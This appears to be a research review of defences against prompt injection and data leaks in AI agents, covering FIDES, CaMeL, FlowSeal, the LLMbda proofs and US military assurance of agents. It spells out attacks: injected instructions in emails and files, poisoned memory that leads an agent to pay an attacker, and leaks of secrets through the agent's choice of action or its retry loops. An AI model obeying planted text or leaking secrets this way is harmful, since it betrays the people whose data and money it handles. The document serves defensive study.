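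This works only if the planner can choose its actions without knowing what the emails contain. If the lawyer says "if anyone has asked for a meeting, put it in my calendar", the planner has to know whether anyone has. FIDES can ask the quarantined model and restrict the answer to yes or no, or to an item from a fixed list. The software enforces the restriction while the model is writing, so the answer can't contain a stranger's instructions. The answer remains untrusted, but its label also records that it is a single yes or no, so a policy can accept it where it would reject free text.

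A constrained answer can still be wrong, and an attacker may be able to choose it, so the firm should accept such answers only where it could tolerate any of the possible ones. It may be able to tolerate an unwanted calendar entry, but it probably shouldn't let a yes or no decide whether to release a file. For tasks that need more information, the planner can open a variable and read all of it, but its context then becomes untrusted and the restrictions apply again.

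### What the labels guarantee

Costa and colleagues show that this kind of tracking can enforce *explicit secrecy*, which means that no action copies a secret to a forbidden place. Let *d* stand for all the data that the agent's tools can read or change, and let *g*(*d*) be the result of carrying out a particular series of actions on it. Two versions of the data, *d*₁ and *d*₂, look the same to an outsider if they differ only in their secrets. Explicit secrecy requires that for every series of actions the agent might take,

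if *d*₁ and *d*₂ look the same, then *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) look the same.

The definition changes the secret but holds the agent's actions fixed, so it doesn't cover cases where a different secret might have led the agent to act differently.

Suppose the agent has stored two public web pages in variables, one with directions to the firm's office and one with its cancellation terms. It then reads the confidential memo about the takeover. If the takeover is going ahead, the agent emails a supplier the cancellation terms. Otherwise, it emails the directions. Both pages are public, so the permitted-flow rule allows either email. Explicit secrecy also holds, because once the agent has chosen a page, the email's contents don't depend on the memo. But a supplier who knows how the agent chooses can tell from the page it receives whether the takeover is going ahead. Eight such choices could distinguish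 256 possibilities.

Noninterference would rule this out, because it compares what the agent actually does with each version of the memo. Costa and colleagues judged it too restrictive, because enforcing it would essentially mean blocking every publicly visible action after the agent has used any tool that may read a secret, much like the rule against writing to the network after reading a file. They chose explicit secrecy as a compromise, as earlier systems for phones and web browsers had done. Their model also leaves out side channels, such as the time an agent takes to reply.

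The formal analysis treats the language model as a deterministic function. This matters little for explicit secrecy, because that property applies to each series of actions separately, and each run of a sampling model is a run of some deterministic model once the random draws are fixed. But the analysis can't express that a secret makes an action more likely. That requires the probabilistic form of noninterference.

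The guarantee also depends on correct labels. Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature in May 2026. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), if a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats its data as trusted and public. An agent with one unlabelled connection to an inbox would therefore treat strangers' emails as trusted. Microsoft has asked developers whether the default should be untrusted, which would be safer but block more work.

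### What the AgentDojo percentages compare

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. AgentDojo has 97 office tasks in four simulated environments (a workspace with email and calendar, travel booking, banking and the chat program Slack) and 36 attacks hidden in the data that the agents read. The 2025 results cover two OpenAI models that are now old, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1.

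With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. AgentDojo's scoring still counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers inspected them and found no real injections. For example, the benchmark can count an attack as successful when the agent requests a forbidden action, even if the harness blocks it.

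The policy checks alone were thus enough to stop these attacks, and FIDES's hiding of data mainly makes the protected agent more useful. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1. These are differences in percentage points, and the basic planner in the comparison had the same labels and checks. The average completion rates across the four environments, without attacks, show what protection cost:

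| Model | Basic, no checks | FIDES, no checks | Basic with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 60.6% | 41.9% | 50.0% |
| o1 | 84.0% | 77.6% | 44.4% | 60.8% |

The 6.3% drop that they also report is the gap between the first two columns for o1. It measures how much the variables and the quarantined model reduce performance when nothing is blocked. For GPT-4o, which often misused the variables, the same gap was 23.7 points. The full effect of the security measures is the gap between the first column and the last, which is 34 points for GPT-4o and 23 for o1. Many of the lost tasks required the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file, such as directions for paying a bill, which the policy was meant to prevent.

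The perfect security result is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers labelled a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a real organisation can't know in advance where attacks will appear. Several test policies checked only whether the agent had chosen the action in a trusted context, not whether details such as an account number came from a trusted source. The tested version also left out the enforced yes-or-no answers, because most tasks didn't need them.

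*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual comparison with an unprotected agent acting freely is unfair to labels, because careful organisations make a person approve each consequential action such an agent takes. On AgentDojo with the newer GPT-5, a basic agent with this approval rule finished 35.1% of the tasks without needing approval, compared with 57.1% for FIDES and 72.7% for Prudentia, the paper's extension of FIDES. Prudentia shows the planner the labels and policies so that it can avoid opening variables needlessly.

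Prudentia's planner can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data, which relabels it as trusted. If a colleague's email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user endorses the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if the user overlooks an instruction hidden in the email, the harness will treat that instruction as trusted too.

### Agents that remember earlier requests

*MemLineage* (2026) points out that FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run. This is harmless if the agent also forgets everything else, but many agents now keep notes. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that retrieves an invoice on Monday and stores its details, including a false bank account number added by an attacker. On Tuesday the user says "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the label has disappeared, the account number looks like the firm's own data, and the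 agent pays the wrong person. The attack needs no hidden instruction because the agent is doing what the user asked.

SPA, which Girrens and Wang presented in August 2026, stores the labels with the data. A later planner sees only a description of each stored item, such as "details of the Acme invoice". If the plan uses the item, the harness retrieves its content and original labels.

SPA's planner also has to write its whole plan before any tool runs, in a small language with six kinds of step. A checker works out the label of every value in the plan and rejects the plan if any step would break the policy. Because the plan spells out its conditions, the checker can label those as well. In the example of the two web pages, the plan would contain the step "if the memo confirms the takeover, send the cancellation terms, otherwise send the directions". The condition depends on a secret, so the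 checker treats both emails as secret and rejects the plan, preventing a leak that explicit secrecy allows.

Girrens and Wang ran 949 attacks from AgentDojo against SPA with GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model. Only four attacks succeeded without the label checks, because writing the plan in advance already stopped nearly all of them. No attacks succeeded with the checks, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%, mostly because legitimate plans passed untrusted data to tools that required trusted data.

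The labels might help more against attacks like the false invoice, but the benchmark contains few of those. Girrens and Wang converted its tasks into conversations of two to five requests, in which later requests depend on earlier results. The label checks lowered the completion rate from 62.5% to 35.3% and the share of attacks that succeeded from 0.3% to 0.2%. At least two of the remaining successful attacks were scoring errors, since SPA had rejected the plans. When Girrens and Wang instead showed the planner the stored data without label checks, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded. They acknowledge that these attacks barely test whether an attacker can plant something in an agent's memory for use later.

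### Letting a model decide what to release

Real policies need declassification, but labels can't determine which releases are harmless. Kolluri and colleagues ask a person to approve each action instead of letting their planner request blanket permission to declassify data, because whether a release is appropriate depends so much on the situation. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (September 2026), Shim, Karim and colleagues had a second language model decide which releases to allow.

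They studied people who obtain secrets from an agent through ordinary requests, without prompt injection. In one of their attacks, an agent knows a man's mental-health diagnosis. His ex-wife shares a page that mixes true and false entries about him and asks the agent to delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing confidential, but the entries it leaves reveal the diagnosis. This is the same kind of leak as the choice between two web pages. Such requests extracted 75.6% of the secret items when the defence consisted of detailed instructions to the model.

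Ordinary code enforces FIDES's policies, so Shim and colleagues are mistaken when they write that FIDES would be vulnerable because it leaves enforcement to the language model. The clean-up request could still get past FIDES, because in the AgentDojo tests its policies for deleting emails and files checked only trust. A trusted user who passed the request on could therefore cause the leak.

Their own system, FlowSeal, intercepts every outgoing tool call with ordinary code and tracks which protected records the agent has read. If the recipient isn't authorised to see those records, a system that relied only on labels would block the call. FlowSeal instead gives the records and the proposed output to a separate model, which sees nothing else from the conversation and must answer SAFE or BLOCKED. If the model answers SAFE, FlowSeal sends the output.

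With FlowSeal, the clean-up attack extracted 2.3% of the secret items. Across all the simulated attacks, the figure ranged from 0% to 3.3%. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% of the best competing defence. To test how much these results depended on the second model, the researchers replaced it with fixed answers. The agent completed no harmless tasks when the answer was always BLOCKED. When it was always SAFE, another attack, which disguises the request as joint work on a shared page, extracted 24.9% of the secret items, compared with 0.5% when the second model was used.

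Shim and colleagues prove that FlowSeal never sends content derived from a protected record to an unauthorised recipient unless the second model wrongly answers SAFE. The firm can learn how often that happens only by testing. The clean-up attack leaked at least one item in 2.4% of runs, so someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once. Two older attacks never succeeded in 315 runs each, but by the 3/*n* rule their success rate could still be as high as about 1%, or about 3% if the outcome depends mainly on which of the 105 scenarios was run.

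These figures hold only for the attacks tested. An attacker can't prompt the second model directly but may influence the proposed output it reads, and could look for wording it tends to misjudge. Shim and colleagues also exclude prompt injection from their threat model, so the results don't show how the second model would respond to instructions hidden in that output.

A firm could avoid this dependence by using the second model only to block outputs that the labels would allow. Its mistakes could then block useful outputs but would never release a secret that the labels protect. The firm would still need a person or a fixed rule to approve any output that the labels block, even a harmless reply from an agent that has read one confidential file.

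## A machine-checked confidentiality proof: the LLMbda calculus

FIDES can leak a secret through the agent's choice of action, and FlowSeal relies on a second language model to detect such leaks. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) give a machine-checked proof of a stronger guarantee, a form of noninterference that covers an agent's choices as well as the data it copies. The guarantee applies to every agent written in LLMbda, a small programming language they designed for the purpose.

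### CaMeL: writing the plan before reading the data

Their argument starts from CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. Like FIDES, CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the planner and gives it to a quarantined model that has no tools. Unlike FIDES's planner, which chooses its actions as it goes, CaMeL's planner writes a complete program before any model reads an email.

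Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him of tomorrow's meeting. The planner's program has three steps:

1. Fetch the latest email.
2. Ask the quarantined model for Bob's address in that email.
3. Send a fixed reminder to that address.

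Instructions hidden in the email can't add a fourth step, but they can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which records where each value came from. This record shows that the address came from an untrusted email, so the interpreter can refuse to send the reminder or ask the user first.

The plan is safe from outsiders only if it doesn't let their text control which actions are taken. Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL with its policy checks off, giving it the task of reading a file and following the instructions in it precisely. The planner wrote a program that called whichever tool was named in the file, and injected instructions succeeded in two runs.

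### Two ways around the tracking

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proves that a secret can also leak through a choice between two public messages in a simplified model of CaMeL's normal mode. In this mode, labels follow data but not the conditions that control it. CaMeL's strict mode tracks these conditions too.

Garby and colleagues describe a subtler leak that gets past an interpreter even if it tracks conditions. Suppose a program starts with a public note that reads "no takeover". If a confidential memo confirms the takeover, the program changes the note to "takeover" and the interpreter labels it secret. Otherwise the note keeps its text and its public label, so the program may email it, and the recipient learns that there is no takeover. The interpreter misses this leak because it relabels the note only when the program changes it. J. S. Fenton described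 the problem in 1974, and Garby and colleagues found it in CaMeL's interpreter.

The other weakness is in the software around the interpreter. Planners sometimes write faulty programs, so CaMeL has an ordinary loop that reports an error and requests another attempt. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, such as whether a salary exceeds €500,000. One yes-or-no answer reveals little, and most information-flow methods tolerate it. But CaMeL doesn't track what the loop reveals over repeated attempts, so an attacker who can influence them could change the threshold each time and identify one number among a million with 20 answers. CaMeL censors its error messages to limit this leak, but has no formal guarantee about how much still gets out.

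CaMeL's planner writes code in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) had already attributed part of the difficulty to Python and recommended a language designed for security.

### A leak that no single run shows

A proof about a stochastic agent also needs a suitable definition of a leak. Suppose the law firm's agent sometimes sends the other side a harmless, identically worded reminder. It does so with probability 0.50 if a secret bit is 0 and 0.51 if the bit is 1. No single run shows a leak, because the agent could send or not send the reminder whatever the bit is. The leak is only the difference between the two probability distributions.

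Testers could look for it by running the agent many times with each value of the bit and comparing how often the reminder goes out. They might accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The usual formula then gives the number of runs for each value as

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.51 × 0.49) / 0.01² ≈ 39,000.

A difference of 0.001 would take about 100 times as many. These tests would also cover only one secret, in one situation.

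An outsider who guesses the bit from one outcome is right 50.5% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. But if the agent repeats the decision with the same secret, an outsider who knows both probabilities is right 84% of the time after 10,000 runs and 95% after 27,000.

### Termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference

The strictest definition requires that changing a secret not change the probability of anything an outsider can see. LLMbda guarantees a slightly weaker property, *termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference*, which allows a secret to affect whether a run finishes but not to affect the outsider's view in any other way. A run that the policy stops counts as unfinished.

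Let μ₀(*o*) be the probability that the agent finishes and the outsider sees *o* when the secret has one value, and μ₁(*o*) the same probability when it has another. The strict definition requires μ₀(*o*) = μ₁(*o*) for every *o*. The weaker one requires only that some third set of probabilities, ω, satisfy

μ₀(*o*) ≤ ω(*o*) and μ₁(*o*) ≤ ω(*o*) for every *o*, with Σ ω(*o*) ≤ 1.

In other words, it must be possible to turn both distributions into the same one just by letting more runs finish. The smallest candidate for ω takes the larger of the two probabilities for each outcome, so the property holds exactly when these larger values add up to at most 1. The table applies this to the reminder, first for an agent that always finishes and then for one that sometimes stops:

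| Agent | Secret bit | Reminder | No reminder | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always finishes | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always finishes | 1 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Sometimes stops | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Sometimes stops | 1 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0 |

For the agent that always finishes, the larger values are 0.51 and 0.50. They add up to 1.01, so the agent violates the definition. For the other agent, they are 0.51 and 0.49, which add up to exactly 1, so that agent satisfies it. The second agent would behave identically in both cases if it didn't sometimes get stuck just before sending the reminder.

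Garby and colleagues first tried comparing only the runs that finish, but this definition would wrongly reject the second agent, whose only fault is that some runs stop before finishing. Among its finished runs, the agent sends the reminder 50.5% of the time when the bit is 0 and 51% when it is 1. They derived the right definition from a general method in *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information* (2022), then discovered that earlier researchers had reached equivalent definitions in other ways.

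The definition also limits the size of any leak. The statistical distance between the two distributions, which is half the sum of the differences |μ₀(*o*) − μ₁(*o*)|, can't exceed the average probability that a run doesn't finish. If every run finishes, the distributions must be identical. An agent that stops before finishing in 10% of runs could leak much more, so an organisation relying on this guarantee should record how often that happens.

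### How LLMbda works

LLMbda extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which programs consist of functions, with a few constructs for agents:

| Construct | Effect |
|---|---|
| @*e* | Adds the text *e* to the conversation and returns the model's reply, which may be a program |
| fork *e* | Runs *e* in a copy of the conversation, then discards the copy |
| clear | Empties the conversation |
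| *l* : *e* | Adds the label *l* to the result of *e* |
| assert *l* *e* | Stops the run if the label of *e* is stricter than *l* allows |
| endorse *l* *e* | Can relabel untrusted data as trusted, but can't make a secret public |

CaMeL and FIDES have a built-in quarantined model. In LLMbda, a programmer can build one by forking the conversation, clearing the copy and asking a question there. The law firm's agent could use this to sort a stranger's email into "meeting", "invoice" or "other" without adding the email to its main conversation. The answer is labelled untrusted, but the programmer can endorse it, preferably after checking that it is one of the three words.

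As in FIDES, the conversation has a label. The interpreter also keeps a label for the information that led it to run the current code. If the agent reads the takeover memo and then chooses between two public web pages, everything it does because of that choice counts as secret. A correctly written email tool checks for this and refuses to send either page.

LLMbda prevents the leak through a skipped change by stopping a run if a decision that depends on a secret is about to alter a public conversation. An outsider may still learn something from the stop, because the run continues if the secret has the other value. But a program in LLMbda can't catch this error and try again, so it can't leak more bits this way.

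### What Theorems 1 and 2 guarantee

Theorem 1 establishes termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference for every LLMbda program that doesn't use endorsement, including programs that ask a model for code and run it. It holds for any lattice of labels and protects trustworthiness as well as secrecy. A secret can't influence public results except by stopping a run, and likewise a stranger's email can't influence results labelled trusted.

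Endorsement gives up part of this protection by design, because it lets untrusted data count as trusted. Theorem 2 shows that changing the secrets still can't affect the public results, except through unfinished runs, whatever an attacker writes in the untrusted inputs and whatever the program endorses. The firm's agent might therefore endorse a false account number and pay the wrong person, but it can't use endorsement to turn the takeover memo into public data.

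### The idea of the proof

To prove this for two different secrets, Garby and colleagues need a suitable ω, which they get from an imaginary version of the program. This version skips each calculation as soon as its label becomes secret and continues with an empty value.

Suppose a program first calculates a figure from the secret memo and then sends a public newsletter with probability 0.5. With one version of the memo, the calculation always finishes, so the program sends the newsletter in 50% of runs. With another version, the calculation gets stuck in 10% of runs, which never finish, so the program sends the newsletter in 45% of runs and finishes without sending it in 45%. The imaginary program skips the calculation, so it sends the newsletter in 50% of runs and finishes without sending it in the other 50%, whichever memo it receives.

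The general proof establishes three facts about the imaginary program:

- It reaches each public outcome at least as often as the real one, because skipping a calculation can only remove opportunities to get stuck.
- It gives the same probabilities for both secrets, because it never uses them.
- Its probabilities add up to at most 1.

If ω₀ and ω₁ are its probabilities with the two secrets, then

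μ₀ ≤ ω₀ = ω₁ ≥ μ₁,

so their common value is the ω that the definition requires. In an older proof for simpler programs, Geoffrey Smith and Rafael Alpízar could cut the secret parts out of the program's text. This doesn't work for LLMbda, because a model may write some of the code during the run. Garby and colleagues instead wrote 76 rules for what to skip while the program is running.

### Why it holds for any model

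The proof represents the language model as a table that gives the probability of each possible reply to each conversation. The probabilities can take any values that add up to no more than 1 for each conversation. The result therefore holds whether the model is careful, hijacked by an attacker or trained by its developer to leak. The firm doesn't need a new proof if it switches to a new model.

This is possible because the model can act only through its replies, and every reply inherits the label of the conversation it came from. The model can reveal only secrets that are in the conversation, and if the takeover memo is there, everything the model's code computes is labeled secret.

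The second half of that argument holds only if the reply depends on nothing but the current conversation and chance. A service that draws on a customer's earlier conversations could carry a secret from one conversation to another without a label. A model that the firm had trained on its own files could also reveal their contents, because the proof compares cases that have different secrets in the labelled data but use the same model.

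### What the Lean formalisation covers

Garby and colleagues wrote the definitions, theorems and proofs in Lean 4, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The interpreter that runs the agents is also a Lean program. Theorem 3 connects the interpreter to the other theorems. It shows that if the interpreter runs with replies drawn at random from the model's table, the final results have exactly the probabilities given in those theorems. This rules out the kind of mistake the researchers found in CaMeL, where untrusted text became trusted when it was inserted into a longer string.

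The proof does not cover the code that contacts the model over the network. It treats that code as an unknown function that returns some reply. Users also have to trust Lean and the computer it runs on. The most important gap is that LLMbda represents tools and data sources as functions inside the program, whereas a real mail server runs outside it and somebody would have to connect it correctly.

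*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) also uses Lean, but for agents that run ordinary shell commands. It proves that a policy guarantees rules such as no network access after reading a sensitive file, and enforces the policy by observing what the commands do.

### Results on the banking tasks

Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks to find out whether an agent can do useful work under these restrictions. Randori first tests its program on made-up data, with tools that move no money, and corrects any errors. It then writes a final version, which runs once on the real account. Because all the retries happen before the program runs on real data, they can't reveal anything about that data.

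The benchmark combines 16 tasks with nine attacks each, which gives 144 pairs. With three models and three repetitions, Randori faced 1,296 attacked runs and resisted all but two. The table compares it with CaMeL on the two models that both systems used. Some of CaMeL's attacked runs didn't complete, so its totals are smaller:

| System | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacked runs resisted |
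|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75% | 430 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 65% | 432 of 432 |
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 67% | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 71% | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 38% | 231 of 231 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 38% | 357 of 357 |

Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without its policy checks. But with only 16 different tasks, the 95% confidence intervals extend about 20 points in each direction, so either system could be clearly better. Randori completed many more tasks than CaMeL with its checks on, partly because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and lets its planner endorse untrusted data. Without endorsement, Randori's completion rate with MiMo-v2.5 fell from 65% to 54%.

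The attack results show little about the value of the labels, because CaMeL resisted 99% of attacks even without its checks. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needed a tool or file that a program for the user's task would never use, so writing the program in advance was generally enough to stop the attack. The case for LLMbda's confidentiality rests on the proof. The benchmark mainly shows that an agent can still complete banking tasks under LLMbda's restrictions.

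### Why two attacks succeeded

Both successful attacks were runs of the same pair with GPT-5.2. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request, and the agent paid the attacker.

The tool for sending money accepts only a trusted recipient, and the file was untrusted, so the planner's program endorsed the file's details, which it had to do to complete the task. Theorem 1 doesn't cover programs with endorsement, and Theorem 2 protects only secrets. Paying the wrong person reveals no secret, so it violates neither theorem.

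Without endorsement, the agent would have blocked the attack, but it would also have refused to pay a genuine bill. The agent can't use labels to tell the two apart, because both come from the same file and only the meaning of the text differs. CaMeL's developers found the same case in their tests and excluded it from the attacks they aim to stop. The firm could require a person to confirm new recipients, or accept only accounts from a list it maintains.

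### What stays outside the guarantee

The theorems assume that the labels are right. Like Microsoft's framework, LLMbda treats unlabelled data as public and trusted. A developer can also mislabel a tool. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) describes a tool wrongly declared free of side effects, which stores a private email during one call and returns it in the next. CaMeL then labels the email public and lets the agent send it to a stranger, even in strict mode. LLMbda's theorems wouldn't rule out this leak either if the developer connected such a tool with the same wrong label.

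The definition doesn't include timing in what the outsider can see. If the agent takes longer to reply when the takeover is going ahead, the delay can reveal the secret even if the reply's content does not. *Whisper Leak* (2025) shows that someone watching the network can infer the topic of a prompt from the sizes and timing of a language model's encrypted data packets.

Whether a run finishes can also reveal more in practice than in the definition. An operator who automatically restarts an agent after every refusal recreates CaMeL's retry loop outside the verified program. Live tools can also leak secrets, because the definition covers only the results of finished runs. An agent could send harmless bulletins numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and get stuck when the number equals the secret. The unfinished run has no result in LLMbda's model, but a real mail server would already have sent the bulletins,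 and the last number would reveal the secret.

The company that runs the model can read everything the agent sends to it, however the data is labeled. Willison points out that CaMeL can reduce this exposure, because its planner needs only the user's request and a smaller quarantined model could run on the user's own computer. Randori uses the same model as both the planner and the quarantined model.

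Finally, the agent can do harm through flows that the policy permits, for example by sending an authorised partner a false summary or overpaying the right person. The firm also needs to declassify some information, such as when its lawyers are free, so that it can tell the other side. LLMbda's theory allows for a counterpart of endorsement that makes secrets public, but Theorem 2 would then protect only trustworthiness, not secrecy.

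Dongol proposes a different standard for such agents, which compares the agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. Only leaks that the imaginary agent wouldn't have count. If the user has asked the agent to send the calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an injected instruction to send it reveals nothing that an ordinary request wouldn't, so the standard accepts this. The standard rejects an agent if an injection can make it add a password-reset code. Dongol proves that an agent meets the standard if, as soon as the agent reads untrusted text, the harness permanently withdraws every tool an injection could misuse. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injection triggers a single tool call and that secrets don't affect when the model obeys an injection.

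The law firm's agent couldn't use this defence for its main job, because it has to send an email after reading one. The standard also accepts anything the plan itself discloses, so someone still has to decide whether everyone who asks for a meeting should see the calendar.

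## Accepting an agent on a classified network: US defence requirements and the assurance case

LLMbda's theorems don't cover whether the mail server is connected correctly or whether an operator can switch the agent off. On US military networks, a senior official called the authorising official must weigh such gaps together with the proofs and test results when deciding whether a system may run. To approve it, the official grants an *authority to operate* and formally accepts the remaining risk.

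Suppose an intelligence unit wants an agent to summarise classified reports for its 40 analysts. The official who decides whether to accept the agent first has to know which rules apply to it.

### Rules for weapons and rules for secrets

The best-known US rule on military autonomy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, concerns weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator action. Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon under realistic conditions. The weapon must work as expected against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. It must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request operator input. If its operating state changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again.

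These clauses address two weaknesses of test counts by calling for tests against an adaptive opponent and new tests after a change, but they set no acceptable failure rate. Army Recognition's *US DoD updates Autonomy in Weapon System directive* explains that senior officials must also review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it qualifies for an exemption.

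The current text dates from January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September. Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, relaying a Washington Post report on UN talks that month, said the revision was still under way, and the department doesn't appear to have published a new version since.

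At those talks, American and Russian diplomats removed a requirement that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner from a draft global agreement, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*. The White House memorandum requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but it doesn't list predictability. The closest term is controllability, which means the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Corrective action is useful if a drone strays off course, but it can't undo the disclosure of a secret.

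An agent that summarises reports isn't a weapon, so Directive 3000.09 wouldn't normally apply to it. However, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the "kill chain", the whole process that leads to a strike, as a weapon system. Under that definition, an agent whose summaries help to select targets might need approval as part of a weapon as well as permission to handle secrets.

The authority to operate concerns the protection of classified information. Under the long-standing federal process, the system's owner assesses how much harm a leak or failure would do and selects security controls to match, such as access limits and logging. An assessor tests the controls. The authorising official then refuses, approves, or approves for a limited time or under conditions, and monitoring continues afterwards. The standards institute NIST writes much of the technical guidance for civilian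 agencies, but its remit excludes national security information. A separate Committee on National Security Systems writes most of the rules for classified systems.

The June memorandum told that committee and the White House budget office to issue a policy on AI in such systems within 90 days. It also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard test methods for review. The officials may write these methods "at appropriate classification levels", so outsiders may never see some of the tests.

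### Language models on secret networks

In May 2026 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, would deploy their AI on its Impact Level 6 and 7 networks. Level 6 networks handle secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, 2026). Staff had already deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the department's unclassified platform in five months. Under secretary Emil Michael said that Google's agents would start on unclassified networks and then move to classified and top secret ones (Bloomberg Government, *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work*, 2026).

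Admitting a company to a network doesn't determine what a particular agent should be able to do there, because the risk also depends on the agent's harness.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* reports that in October Michael ordered a study of how commercial AI gets onto classified networks, including whether several military departments could share one authorisation. Sharing would save a lot of repeated work on the model and the harness. It would be riskier for evidence about folder permissions and lists of readers, because these differ between units.

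### What an assurance case contains

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated environment. Safety engineers use them for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. Each one starts with a claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each claim directly.

A small claim about an agent might be that it can't send email. The evidence is that the harness's code contains no email function, and the argument is that the model can act only through the harness. This assumes that the installed harness is the one the engineers examined. Someone might object that the harness also lets the agent run commands on its computer, and a command can contact a mail server. Specialists call such a doubt a *defeater*. The engineers then have to remove the command tool, show that the commands can't reach the network,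 or give up the claim.

A doubt can also concern the evidence, for instance if the program that scored the tests missed half the leaks. Or it can concern the step from evidence to claim, since the evidence may be accurate but come from tests on documents unlike those in use. A good case lists these doubts with their answers and marks those that remain open.

Camacho (2026), in *Why autonomous systems must be assured like weapons systems*, argues that military users need this kind of argument for the whole system. Camacho treats the AI model as an uncertain component that other parts must keep within bounds. Camacho works for Parasoft, which sells software-testing tools, but gives a sound reason, which is that the outcome can be unacceptable even when every component works as designed.

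### A case for the summarising agent

The unit's agent has two tools, one that opens reports in a single folder and one that saves summaries for the analysts. It writes 200 summaries a day. The model runs on the classified network because whoever hosts a model can read everything it processes.

The top claim is that for the next year, nothing from the reports will leave the authorised group through the agent. "Through the agent" matters because an analyst could always leak a report without it. The authorised group for a summary consists of the people entitled to know everything the summary reveals, which may be fewer than 40. The claim divides into five parts:

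| Part | What it claims | Main evidence | Rests on | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow limits | Only people who may read all of a summary's sources can open it | Machine-checked proof about the harness | Proof | A report has the wrong label |
| Model behaviour | The agent flags summaries that reveal more than their sources do separately | Tests on realistic reports | Statistics | A report contains instructions from an adversary |
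| Configuration | The installed system matches the one in the proof | Automatic comparisons and attempts to connect to the outside | Judgement, helped by mechanical checks | Nobody thought of some route out |
| Updates | No change takes effect until the unit has renewed the evidence it affects | Version records and contract terms | Judgement | The supplier changes the model without notice |
| Stopping | Operators can cut the agent off within a minute | Repeated drills | Statistics and judgement | Nobody notices the problem in time |

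**Flow limits.** The harness enforces the limits in this claim with lists of permitted readers, as FIDES does. LLMbda shows that a proof can also cover leaks through an agent's choice of action. The unit's engineers would have to prove the corresponding property for their own harness.

Any such proof assumes that the labels are correct. According to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, an Air Force notice in August attributed high error rates and frequent overclassification to outdated programs. An overly strict label keeps useful summaries from analysts, and an overly loose one lets the wrong people read a secret even though the proof is still valid.

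A summary may need a higher classification than any of its sources, even when those sources are labelled correctly. Suppose one secret report lists fuel deliveries to an air base and another lists cancelled leave for its crews. Together they reveal the date of a top secret operation. US classification rules cover this problem under the name "compilation". A harness that gives combined data the stricter of its sources' labels would mark a summary of the two reports secret, when it should be top secret.

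**Model behaviour.** The unit therefore tells the agent to flag such summaries for a classification officer, and has to measure how often it fails to. Suppose one summary in 100 has the problem, or 730 of the 73,000 the agent writes in a year. To support a limit of one expected miss a year, the 3/*n* rule requires about 2,200 tests on such combinations without a miss. The proof of the harness's flow limits doesn't make the model more reliable, but it reduces the number of summaries that depend on the model's reliability from 73,000 to 730. Without those flow limits, supporting the same miss rate would require about 219,000 clean tests.

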